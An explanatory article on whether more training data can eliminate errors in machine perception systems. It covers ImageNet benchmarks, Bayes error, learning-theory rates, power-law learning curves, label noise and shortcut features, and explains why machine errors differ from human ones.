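# Can more data drive machine perception errors to zero, and why do the remaining errors differ from human ones?

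## Error rates, irreducible error and internal representations

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence that turns raw sensory input into a description a computer can use, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the words in a recording. Since about 2012, the leading systems have been neural networks, which learn to do this from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training on more examples has generally reduced mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether enough examples would eliminate them, and about why the remaining mistakes often occur on inputs that people find easy.

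Training starts with a collection of images, each paired with the right answer, called its label. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, and it turns each image into a score for every possible answer. A training procedure compares the scores with the label, shifts each number slightly so that the labelled answer would have scored higher, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The numbers are then fixed, and the network is tested on images that were not in the training set. Only mistakes on these images count towards the error rate, because a large enough network can store the training answers.

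### ImageNet

The best-known collection of this kind is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 14,197,122 images filed under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these headings as its classes, including about 120 breeds of dog. From 2012 the contest supplied 1,281,167 labelled training images and 50,000 validation images, and the organisers withheld the labels of 100,000 test images.

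The organisers collected pictures by typing class names into image search engines in several languages. They then paid online workers to say whether each picture contained the named object, such as a Burmese cat, and kept the pictures that won a convincing majority. The workers were never asked an open question about what was in the picture. Many photographs contain several of the thousand classes, but each photograph has only one label.

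According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error in the ImageNet classification contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network from Toronto won, and then to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest. Most of the fall came from better networks and training, since the official training set stayed at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 million images throughout. Adding extra ImageNet pictures to the 2012 training set reduced the Toronto team's error modestly, from 16.4% to 15.3%.

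The ImageNet contest is over, but researchers still use its test. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on ImageNet the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition.

### What an error rate measures

An error rate is the share of inputs from a stated source on which a system gives the wrong answer. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) define it as the probability that a classifier's answer h(x) differs from the label y when the input x and its label are drawn at random from a distribution P. Because the rate depends on P, the same network has one error rate on ImageNet's test photographs, another on dashboard video at night, and probably a third on video of the same street in snow.

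Error rates also depend on the scoring rule. The contest let a system name five classes and counted a mistake only when none of them matched the label (top-5 error). Top-1 error, which allows only one guess, is much higher. EVA-02, the most accurate of ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, has a top-1 error of 8.7% against the original labels, nearly a decade after top-5 error fell below 2.5%.

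Some of those ten are vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together and can match pictures with captions, describe pictures or answer questions about them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, has a top-1 error of 27.5% on the same images. So a newer and much more versatile system can do worse on images from this source than a classifier trained for them.

The term "human-level" also needs care, because the human error rate usually cited for ImageNet, 5.1% top-5 error, comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, got 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, scored 12.0% on 258 images where GoogLeNet scored 5.8%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported what its authors believed to be the first published result better than 5.1%, but cautioned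 that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

One reason a test score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. *WILDS* (2020) assembled ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, including tumour images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera traps. On all ten, models trained in the standard way performed substantially worse on data from outside the training source than on data from within it.

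The long tail is the many kinds of input that are each rare but together common. Much of it is hard to see in ImageNet because every class has exactly 50 validation images, however common the object is. But rare kinds of input still occur within classes. Volkov and colleagues marked the images in which the object appears as a toy, drawing or other imitation. Among images with a single valid label, all ten models did worse on these imitations, by 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points.

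### Four meanings of zero error

"Zero error" can mean at least four things, and arguments about whether data can deliver it often slide from one to another.

- **On the recorded labels.** The system matches every label in the test set as it stands. Where a label is wrong, the system can succeed only by reproducing the mistake.
- **On the true answers.** The pictures are the same, but the reference answers are correct and complete. By the count of Volkov and colleagues, about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are incorrect. Against their new labels, which accept any of the classes visible in a picture, GPT-5.4's error falls from 27.5% to 22.4%, while EVA-02's barely moves, from 8.7% to 8.6%.
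- **In use.** The system makes no mistakes on whatever the hospital, the road or the telephone line delivers, including shifted inputs and the long tail.
- **In the worst case.** No adversary can find an input that fools the system, even by altering a picture slightly and deliberately (an adversarial example).

A perfect test score would not show that a system's error rate is zero, even for inputs from the same source as the test. If a system made no mistakes on 50,000 independently drawn images, the usual statistical bound would put its error rate below about 3 in 50,000, or one in 17,000, with 95% confidence. An error rate of one in 17,000 is excellent for sorting holiday photographs but may be poor for a car that processes many images a second.

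### Bayes error

Some errors are unavoidable because the input does not determine the answer. Suppose that 4% of the images from some source are so blurred that two answers are equally likely, and that the rest are perfectly clear. The best a classifier can do on a blurred image is pick one of the two answers, which will be wrong half the time. So no classifier can average below 2% error on these images overall, however much data it is trained on.

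The lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a task is its Bayes error. For a task with two classes, let η(x) be the probability that the right answer for input x is "yes". The best guess is whichever answer is likelier, and it fails with probability min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. The Bayes error is the average of this quantity over all inputs:

Bayes error = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}]

In the example this comes to 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.02. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that the value is zero only when the classes separate completely. They expect it to be low for natural photographs and higher for medical images, where even trained staff disagree about the right answer.

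Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, distinguish difficulty that comes from having too few samples from difficulty built into the data distribution. More training data can fix a shortage of samples but not ambiguity in the input. A sharper camera might reduce that ambiguity, because it changes the task. In practice the two kinds of difficulty are hard to tell apart, because calculating the Bayes error exactly requires full knowledge of the distribution, which nobody has for real photographs. An error curve that levels off as data grows may have reached the Bayes error or stalled above it for some other reason.

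The Bayes error also depends on where the labels came from. Suppose every image clearly belongs to one of two classes, but a clerk flips 3% of the labels at random. The Bayes error is then zero when measured against the true classes and 3% when measured against the clerk's labels, because no classifier can predict which labels were flipped.

A subtler case is CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, 32 pixels on a side. Its original labels go back to image searches made before the pictures were shrunk. Other researchers later asked about 50 people to classify each shrunken test image and used the spread of their answers to estimate η(x). Ushio and colleagues show that the Bayes error calculated from those answers was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer, a modern type of network. A system cannot beat the Bayes error of its own task, except by luck on a finite test. The people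 had been doing a harder task than the one the network was scored on.

### Representations

A network turns an image's pixels into a final answer through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Each list is the network's representation of the image at that layer. In a brain, the representation is a pattern of activity across neurons. An outside observer can learn little from a single list, but can learn more by comparing the lists for different images. Two images are similar for a given system when they produce similar lists or patterns.

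Most people shown photographs of a husky on snow, a husky on grass and a wolf on snow would group the two huskies together. A network whose training pictures of wolves nearly all had snow in them might group the two snow scenes instead, and it would then be liable to call the husky on snow a wolf. The mistake follows from what the network treats as similar. Snow here is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

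Researchers often collect human judgements for such comparisons by showing people three items and asking which is the odd one out, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) sets out the standard calculation for comparing brains and networks. For each system, researchers tabulate how different its responses are to every pair of images, then check whether two systems' tables rank the pairs in the same order. This avoids having to match individual neurons with individual numbers in a network, which do not correspond.

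No representation can reduce a system's error below the Bayes error. Theisen and colleagues prove that re-encoding the input reversibly leaves the Bayes error unchanged, and an encoding that discards information can only leave it the same or raise it. A representation can affect the amount of error above that minimum and which inputs it falls on.

### The two claims and their rivals

The first claim is that more data alone cannot remove all error. In its weakest form, this is true of any task whose Bayes error is above zero. The more interesting version is that errors will also persist on inputs with clear answers, because the training data will always miss some rare cases, inputs in use differ from those in training, or an adversary searches for failures.

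The main rival explanation is that much of the remaining error comes from wrong test labels or ambiguous answers rather than from the systems, and that the best systems have little left to learn on these tests. Ishida and colleagues suggest that networks such as the Vision Transformer have reached, or are about to reach, the Bayes error on small benchmarks. The CIFAR-10 episode is a reason to be cautious about that estimate. Theisen and colleagues used synthetic copies of benchmarks for which they could calculate the Bayes error exactly. They found models very near the optimum in some cases but not in others, and their method handled only images up to 32 by 32 pixels. We can't tell from either result how much of the error on full-sized ImageNet photographs is avoidable.

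The second claim is that machine errors differ from human errors because the internal representations differ. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, security specialist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) make the first half of this claim about AI in general. They argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. AI mistakes, they write, occur at seemingly random points and with full confidence. Schneier and Sanders write mainly about language models and argue from examples, without counting errors, so their essay offers a hypothesis about perception systems, not evidence. They also concede that some of the oddities are fairly human. People's answers to opinion polls,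 like a chatbot's answers, shift with the wording of the question.

In an early comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors that GoogLeNet and their better-trained human annotator made on 1,500 ImageNet images. Small or thin objects accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the person's. Fine distinctions between species and breeds accounted for 37% of the person's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Yet both missed the same 30 images, where independent errors at their two rates would have produced about five shared misses. People also disagree with each other. Of the 204 images that both human annotators labelled, only one annotator was wrong on 25 and both were wrong on five.

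Even a clear difference between human and machine errors would not show that different internal representations cause it. About 24% of the person's mistakes happened because they did not realise that the right class was among the thousand options, which has little to do with vision. Two observers with identical representations will also disagree on truly ambiguous images because they guess differently.

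The rival to the second claim is that the difference is temporary, and that larger models trained on richer data are becoming more human-like. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, discuss a recent argument that the representations of different AI models converge as the models become larger and more capable, perhaps towards a shared statistical model of reality. Models could, however, all converge on representations that are unlike those of people. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) makes a more direct claim of similarity to people in its title. If that is right, and representations do drive errors, the largest models should by now be making more of their mistakes on the images that people get wrong.

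## Learning theory on when error falls to zero, and how fast

A learning curve plots a system's error rate against the number of examples it trained on. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies these curves, can settle part of the first claim because it establishes what any learning method could achieve under stated conditions. Under one set of conditions, error provably falls to zero, but changing a single condition can leave an error that no amount of data will remove.

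### Three speeds of learning

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, studied how fast error can fall on tasks with two possible answers, such as "cat" and "no cat". A learner sees n labelled examples and then produces a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input. They assume that some class of candidate rules, fixed in advance, contains a perfect rule, or at least rules with error as close to zero as one likes. This excludes any task whose Bayes error is above zero. They also assume that training examples and test inputs are drawn independently from the same source.

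Under these assumptions, the best guaranteed learning curve for all but a few trivial classes takes one of three forms. Error falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly.

Any class with a finite number of rules allows exponential learning. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of which one is perfect and each of the others errs on at least 1% of inputs. A flawed rule fits n random examples with probability at most 0.99^n. The chance that at least one flawed rule fits them all is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.99^n, which is about 4% after 1,000 examples and about 2 in a million after 2,000. After 2,000 examples, a learner that picks any rule that fits them all has almost certainly found the perfect one.

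The 1/n case arises when the learner has to locate a cut-off on a continuous scale. For example, each input might be a brightness between 0 and 1, and the right answer might be "day" whenever the brightness exceeds some unknown value. From the examples, the learner knows only that the cut-off lies between the brightest "night" and the darkest "day". If the brightness values are evenly spread, this gap averages about 2/n, so doubling the data halves it, but it never closes. If brightness comes in whole-number levels, the gap closes once the learner has seen the levels on either side of the cut-off. Bousquet and colleagues show that whole-number cut-offs can be learned at an exponential rate.

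Error can fall arbitrarily slowly when the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the class contains every possible way of labelling them. The label of one number then gives no information about the label of any other. If a learner remembers the labels it has seen, its error still tends to zero, whatever the source. But no speed is guaranteed, because for any learner and any schedule of falling error, however slow, there is a source on which the learner's error exceeds the schedule infinitely often.

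No class has a best guaranteed rate that falls between these cases, such as 1/√n. The proof sorts classes using a game in which an adversary presents inputs one at a time, the learner guesses each answer, and the adversary then gives an answer that must remain consistent with at least one rule in the class. If the learner has a strategy that limits it to finitely many mistakes, exponential learning is possible. With brightness cut-offs, the adversary can always pick a value inside the remaining gap and contradict the learner's guess, so the learner never stops making mistakes. In a harder version of the game, the adversary presents a larger batch of inputs each round and may give the batch any pattern of answers. If the adversary can do this forever, the class has no guaranteed rate.

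The older PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework gives a different result because it considers the worst source for each training-set size, and so allows only a 1/n guarantee or none. Bousquet and colleagues keep the source fixed while the data grows, as engineers do when they measure a learning curve. Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi (2022) extended the theorem beyond yes-or-no questions in *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework*, proving that the same three speeds apply to any fixed number of answers, which covers a thousand-class task like ImageNet.

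The exponential case implies little about practice. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, at 256 levels per colour, can take about 10^362,500 different values, so the number of possible rules is finite and the theorem guarantees exponential learning if a perfect rule exists. But the constants depend on the source, and the rapid fall might begin only after more examples than anyone could collect. The theorem is also about the best possible learner. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class that allows exponential learning, but on which a learner that picks a rule consistent with its training data can be arbitrarily slow.

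Finally, the theorem is about average error on inputs from the source. It does not guarantee low error when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the inputs that cause errors may be rare and still lie close to ordinary images.

### When no candidate rule is perfect

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption that a perfect rule exists. Error then falls towards the lowest error available in the class. The excess above that level still falls exponentially for a finite class. For an infinite class, it falls almost exponentially, somewhat faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the class.

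Error can level off above zero for two reasons. The first is the Bayes error, which no rule can beat. The second is that the learner may choose from a set of rules too narrow to contain the best one. If the true boundary between two categories is a circle and the learner considers only straight lines, its error will level off above the Bayes error even with infinite data. Widening the set of rules removes this second part of the floor, but may also remove any guarantee on how fast error falls.

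The choice of learning method matters here too. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) proves that the simplest method, picking the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training set, has only three possible guaranteed rates, and the almost-exponential one is not among them. Neither result identifies which class of rules a neural network effectively searches during training, so an engineer cannot use either one to work out which curve to expect.

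### The arithmetic of a power law

Engineers usually summarise a measured learning curve with a formula:

error = a·n^(−c) + floor

Here n is the number of training examples, a sets the scale, and c is the scaling exponent. If the error floor is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/c) times the data, and cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/c) times.

| Scaling exponent c | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
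|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | about 10 times | about 2,150 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Suppose a system errs on 10% of inputs after a million examples, and that c is 0.3. Each tenfold cut in error then takes about 2,150 times as many examples, so the system would need about 2.2 billion to reach 1% and about 4.6 trillion to reach 0.1%. This calculation assumes no error floor, so error tends to zero as n grows, but it is above zero at every finite n.

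A floor increases the data needed to reduce error well before error reaches the floor. Suppose error again starts at 10%, but c is 0.5 and the floor is 2%. Halving the total error to 5% means cutting the part above the floor from 8 points to 3, which takes about 7 times the data, instead of 4 times without a floor. Reaching 2.5% takes 256 times the data, and no amount of data brings error below 2%.

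It can be very hard to tell from a measured curve whether error has a floor. For example, two formulas can both give 10% error at one million examples and 5% at ten million, the first with c = 0.3 and a floor of zero, the second with c = 0.5 and a floor of 2.7%. Between those two sizes, the curves never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, which ordinary variation between training runs might hide. At a trillion examples, the first formula predicts 0.16% error and the second 2.7%.

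For some problems, an error floor can be derived mathematically. Klug and Heckel (2023), in *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, analysed a simple linear method for removing noise from images, assuming that the clean images vary in only d independent ways. They proved that with N training examples, the error is at most about d/N plus a floor set by the noise. Once d/N is small compared with the floor, more examples hardly help. In this task, any remaining difference from the clean image counts as error, but in classification, noise creates a floor only if it makes the correct answer uncertain, and a bus in a grainy photograph is still easy to recognise.

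In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) notes that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically give exponents of 1/2 or 1 once the data outnumber the parameters, but exponents were below 1/2 in the large-scale experiments he reviews. He conjectures that error falls this slowly only when the data have unbounded complexity, so that no finite model can capture everything in them.

Under the assumptions of Bousquet and colleagues' theorem, if the class allows a 1/n rate, the best learner's error must eventually fall at least that fast. A curve that keeps falling with an exponent of 0.3 is slower than that. Either the class has no guaranteed speed, the learner isn't the best available, an assumption is false, or the training sets are still too small to show the eventual behaviour, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

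### How rare cases produce a power law

Hutter explains slow learning curves by a long tail of rare kinds of input. In this model, inputs come in distinct kinds, kind i appears with probability p_i, and all inputs of the same kind share a label. The learner only memorises, so it answers correctly if it has seen that kind before and is counted as wrong otherwise.

A kind of input with frequency p has probability (1 − p)^n of being absent from n training examples. If it makes up one input in a thousand, it has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 examples and a 0.7% chance of being absent from 5,000. If it makes up one input in a million, reaching those same percentages takes one million and five million examples.

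The learner errs when the next input belongs to an unseen kind. Adding up over all kinds gives the expected error:

expected error = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

Each term falls exponentially as n grows. The sum can fall much more slowly, because rarer kinds make up most of what is left once the terms for common kinds have become small. At any given n, kinds with a frequency of around 1/n contribute most.

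How slowly the sum falls depends on how the frequencies thin out. Many natural collections roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some positive number α. A short calculation then gives the scaling exponent:

1. Frequency drops to about 1/n at rank r ≈ n^(1/(1+α)). The learner has probably met most kinds that are more common than this, and missed most that are rarer.
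2. The combined probability of all kinds beyond rank r is proportional to r^(−α).
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)), so c = α/(1+α).

With α = 1, frequency falls with the square of the rank and c is 0.5. At n = 10,000, the dividing rank is around 100, and the kinds beyond it hold roughly a hundredth of the probability. At n = 1,000,000, the rank is around 1,000 and the kinds beyond it hold roughly a thousandth, so 100 times the data cuts the error tenfold. If c is 0.3, α is about 0.43 and the tail is heavier. With α = 0.1, c is only 0.09, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times the data. Hutter derives the same relation more carefully with an integral, and his simulations match it closely.

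Other frequency distributions give different error curves. If there are m equally common kinds, error falls exponentially, as (1 − 1/m)^n. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, error is proportional to 1/n. Hutter also tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of which appear only once. The curve was close to a power law at moderate n and then dropped faster, because a book contains a finite number of different words. So a power law fitted to the middle of a curve can overestimate the error at its end.

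This model belongs to the class of all labellings of the whole numbers, for which Bousquet and colleagues prove that no speed of learning is guaranteed. Hutter shows what sets the speed for a particular source. The model also predicts that the remaining errors fall on rare kinds of input, regardless of how easy a person finds them.

Hutter's model is limited because its learner cannot generalise. A person or a network that knows ten breeds of dog will usually recognise an eleventh as a dog, but Hutter's learner has to learn each new breed from scratch. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning, but believes it captures at least one true reason for power laws. His analysis also applies to learners that generalise, provided the inputs fall into fixed groups whose members share a label. But a network may well change its groups as it trains on more data, and then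 his formula need not hold.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a rival derivation of the power law from work on kernel regression, a method that predicts from training examples weighted by their similarity to the new input. Kernel regression yields a power law when the pattern to be learned splits into components whose strengths also follow a power law. The paper notes that kernel methods only approximate deep networks and are too limited to explain the success of modern vision and language models. Still, a measured power law doesn't prove that rare kinds are the cause, because kernel regression produces one without memorising any rare kinds.

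### Wrong labels in testing and in training

Wrong test labels always put a limit on what a score can show. Suppose that a two-class test has a share q of its labels flipped at random, independently of the system's mistakes, and that the system's true error rate is e. The measured error is then:

measured error = q + (1 − 2q)·e

If q is 3%, as in the clerk example, a system with a true error of 1% has a measured error of 3.94%, and one with a true error of 0.1% has a measured error of 3.09%. A tenfold reduction in true error therefore lowers measured error by less than one percentage point, and the learning curve levels off at 3% even as true error keeps falling toward zero.

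Systematic labeling mistakes can have the opposite effect. If the people who label the training and test sets all give a breed the same wrong name, a system can learn the mistake and have it marked as correct. Measured error could then reach zero while true error stays above zero.

Wrong training labels, by contrast, need not keep error above zero, because the correct labels can outnumber them. If 30% of the labels in a two-class training set are flipped at random, about 70 of every 100 clear photographs of a cat are still labelled "cat". Given enough examples, a learner that chooses the most common label among similar images will get the right answer.

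Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) made this precise for three standard methods in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. If fewer than half of the training labels are flipped at random, two of the methods still approach the Bayes error as the training set grows. One is nearest-neighbour classification, which takes a vote among the most similar training examples (the number of examples used must grow with the training set). The other is the support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on either side. Linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, usually stays above the Bayes error unless the two classes are equally common.

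They illustrated this with two overlapping clouds of points, one holding 90% of the data, for which the Bayes error is 7.0%. After they flipped 30% of the training labels, the error of linear discriminant analysis stayed clearly above 7.0% however many examples they added. Flipping makes the rarer class appear to hold 34% of the data instead of 10%, and the method uses those proportions to place its boundary. Whether label noise keeps the error above the Bayes error can therefore depend on the method.

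With more classes, training can tolerate even more noise. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise* that with ten classes, up to 90% of the training labels can be wrong without raising the lowest error a learner can approach, as long as the wrong labels are evenly spread. At 80% wrong, the true class still gets 20% of the labels and each wrong class about 9%. The result depends on the true class remaining the most common label for each kind of input.

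When that condition fails, more data no longer brings error down to the Bayes error. For example, if most labellers mistake a rare dog breed for a similar common one, more examples reinforce the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the labels carry no useful signal on a share ε of inputs, then in the worst case any learner that sees only those labels has an error at least ε(K − 1)/K above the Bayes error, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and a share of 5%, that gap is 4.5 percentage points.

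Real labelling mistakes are probably a mixture of both kinds. Zhu and colleagues studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got 40% of the training labels wrong. They estimated that the most common label was wrong for at most about 4% of images. A simple classifier trained on these labels had an error rate of 4.3% on the test set. The two figures are consistent, but they aren't independent evidence because both were obtained using the same image features.

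That classifier worked on features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. When the team trained a whole network directly on noisy labels, its test error rose with the amount of noise, because a large network can memorise the wrong labels. The guarantees apply to learners that fit a suitably limited class of rules, so engineers can't assume they hold for every network.

The learner also may not know how the labels went wrong. Suppose that 60% of the labels on one kind of image are "wolf" and 40% are "husky". The labels may be accurate and the images ambiguous, or all of the animals may be huskies and most labellers mistaken. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most problems of this sort, noisy labels alone do not determine the best rule. This does not contradict the more hopeful results, because they assume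 that the noise leaves the best answer unchanged.

Where that assumption holds and a perfect rule exists, label noise may not slow learning much. *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models* (2021) derives a lower bound on the error of any learner after n examples. Under the noise conditions it analyses, moderate label noise barely changes this bound as n grows. Practical methods may have much higher error than the bound.

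### Why shortcut features survive unlimited data

All the guarantees so far assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Without that assumption, a learner can still make errors in use even if it has unlimited data and perfect labels, and the rules it can choose from include a perfect one.

Suppose every cat in the training source has a cat's shape and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's shape and skin. A rule that classifies by shape and a rule that classifies by texture will then give the same answer on every image from that source, so both have zero training error and zero error on any test drawn from it. Even a billion more images from the source would not show whether the task is to classify by shape or by texture.

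In use, the system may meet inputs on which the cues conflict, such as a cat-shaped statue with a surface like elephant skin. The training data might have been meant to teach either of two tasks, one defined by shape and the other by texture. With only two classes, any answer on a conflicting input is right for one task and wrong for the other. If conflicting inputs make up a share s of inputs in use, the learner's error rates on the two tasks add up to at least s, so at least one of them is s/2 or more. If that share is 10%, for example, the learner is wrong on at least 5% of inputs for one of the tasks. This lower bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

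The argument does not predict which cue a network will use. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes a training set in which colour, shape and scale all predict the label equally well, so only test images with mismatched cues can reveal what a network has learned. Networks tended to prefer some cues to others. The paper's explanation is that far more settings of a network's adjustable numbers implement the preferred cues than the neglected ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) attributes such preferences to the network's structure, training data, training goal and training procedure. A designer might therefore be able to build in a preference for shape. This would add information that the training data lacks, so the designer would have to know that shape is the right cue.

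The other remedy is different data. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, tests drawn from the same source as the training data, as most benchmarks are, cannot distinguish an intended solution from a shortcut. Correctly labeled images with conflicting cues can, because the shortcut rule gets them wrong, and adding them to the training data counts against that rule. If one training image in 10,000 has conflicting cues on average, the pure texture rule has a 37% chance of fitting all of 10,000 examples and less than a 1% chance of fitting all of 50,000. The original guarantee then applies again if the inputs in use come from this broader source.

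Even so, a network isn't limited to two pure rules. It could classify by texture and memorise the conflicting images as exceptions, which would fit the training set perfectly but still fail on most new conflicting images. Whether it does so depends on how common and varied the conflicting images are, and on which kinds of rule its training favours.

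## Experiments that increase the training data

Engineers cannot predict from theory which learning curve a real system will follow, so they measure it. They typically draw random subsets of increasing size from one large collection, train a network on each subset, and test all the networks on the same inputs. The result depends on whether they also enlarge the network or train it for longer as the subsets grow, and some of the disagreement between published curves comes from these choices.

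### Power laws in images and speech

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu (2017), reports the largest set of such experiments up to that time. The experiments covered images, speech, translation and text prediction, and took the equivalent of about 50 years on a single graphics processor. At each subset size, the researchers searched for the network size that gave the lowest error, so that error would not stay high because the network was too small for its data.

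They divide a learning curve into three regions. With very few examples, a network does no better than guessing. In the middle region, error falls as a power law. In the last region, error levels off at a floor, which they attribute to the Bayes error plus other causes, such as wrong labels.

On ImageNet, networks did little better than guessing until the training set had about 25 images per class. From there to 800 images per class, the largest subset, the scaling exponent was 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5 error. Halving the top-1 error therefore takes about 9 times the data, and halving the top-5 error about 4 times. Both exponents come from the same photographs, so the exponent depends partly on how strictly mistakes are counted. In speech recognition, with up to 11,940 hours of labelled recordings, the share of wrong characters fell with an exponent of about 0.3 for two very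 different network designs. Better designs reduced the error at a given amount of data, but Hestness and colleagues found nothing that increased the exponent.

The experiments reached the third region only on toy problems, not on any real task. But the power-law part of the ImageNet curve covers just a 32-fold increase in data, over which top-1 error falls by a factor of about three. A floor of a few percentage points would be hard to see over such a short range, so these experiments are weak evidence against one.

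In the speech experiments, some error floors also came from the size of the network rather than from the task. A network with 1.7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. One with 6 million levelled off at around 860 hours, and one with 87 million stayed close to the general trend for longer. A flat curve may therefore only mean that the network is too small to use more data.

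### Floors above the Bayes error

Even a large enough network can stop improving before it reaches the Bayes error. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, trained one network, the teacher, on part of CIFAR-10 and used it to label the rest of the images. The teacher always gives the same label to the same image, so the Bayes error of this task is zero, and another network of at least the same size could in principle copy the teacher exactly. Yet the error of the networks he trained on those labels levelled off above zero as their data grew, though CIFAR-10 is a small dataset. Rosenfeld conjectures that a differently designed learner could reach zero error on such a task with a finite dataset, which would mean that the remaining error came from the way these networks learn.

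In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021), Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues found another kind of error floor in more than 4,800 image-recognition experiments. Other researchers had trained most of the networks they used for other purposes, on either JFT, a collection of 303 million images, or 14 million images from the full ImageNet. This first round of general training is called pre-training. Abnar's team then froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to its internal representation, using only a few labelled images per class from a new task. They wanted to know whether networks that made fewer mistakes on their pre-training task would also make fewer on the new one.

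It usually did, but with shrinking returns. The best results roughly followed this formula:

error on new task = k·(error on pre-training task)^α + floor

Here k and α are constants that depend on both tasks. On some tasks, such as identifying tissue types in microscope images of colorectal cancer, the improvement stopped within the range of networks studied.

For the same new task, the fitted floor in this formula changed when the team switched pre-training collections or used more labelled images per class. A task has only one Bayes error, so the floor can't simply be the Bayes error. At most, the lowest of the fitted floors could equal it.

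Abnar and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's representations. On the tissue task, a classifier that read the fifth or sixth layer did better than one that read the final layer. The later layers had adapted most closely to the pre-training categories and lacked the fine detail that the new task needed.

A controlled comparison varied the share of the JFT image dataset used for pre-training from 2% to 100%, and separately varied network size and training time. All three changes moved results along the same curve relating error on the pre-training task to error on the new task. More pre-training images therefore helped the new task only as far as they reduced error on the pre-training task. Adding labelled images from the new task, however, usually lowered the minimum error that pre-training could reach on it.

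### How many examples of each concept?

The largest image collections now consist of pictures paired with text from the same web page. CLIP, a vision-language model, learns from such pairs with one network for images and another for text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its text produce similar lists of numbers. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes and picking the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the system gets no labelled examples from the test's training set.

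Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, questioned the term "zero-shot" because the image-text training pairs from the web may already contain thousands of examples of the concept being tested. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in both the image and the text of a training pair, in five collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs.

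Accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples grew tenfold. Suppose 1,000 pictures of a bird species give 40% accuracy and 10,000 give 50%. Reaching 60% would then take 100,000 pictures, and 70% a million. So steady gains require exponentially more examples. This relation cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy would eventually exceed 100%. Over a short range, it looks much like a power law with a small exponent.

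The finding comes from comparing common and rare concepts within the same collections, so it does not directly measure what happens when a collection grows. Rare concepts might also be harder for reasons other than rarity. Many rare animals, for instance, closely resemble more common ones. Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern after removing 50 million of 200 million training pairs, choosing those most similar to the test images, so near-copies of test images are unlikely to explain the trend. The pattern also held for models trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a different mix of concepts, which makes it less likely that the particular mix of concepts on the web is responsible.

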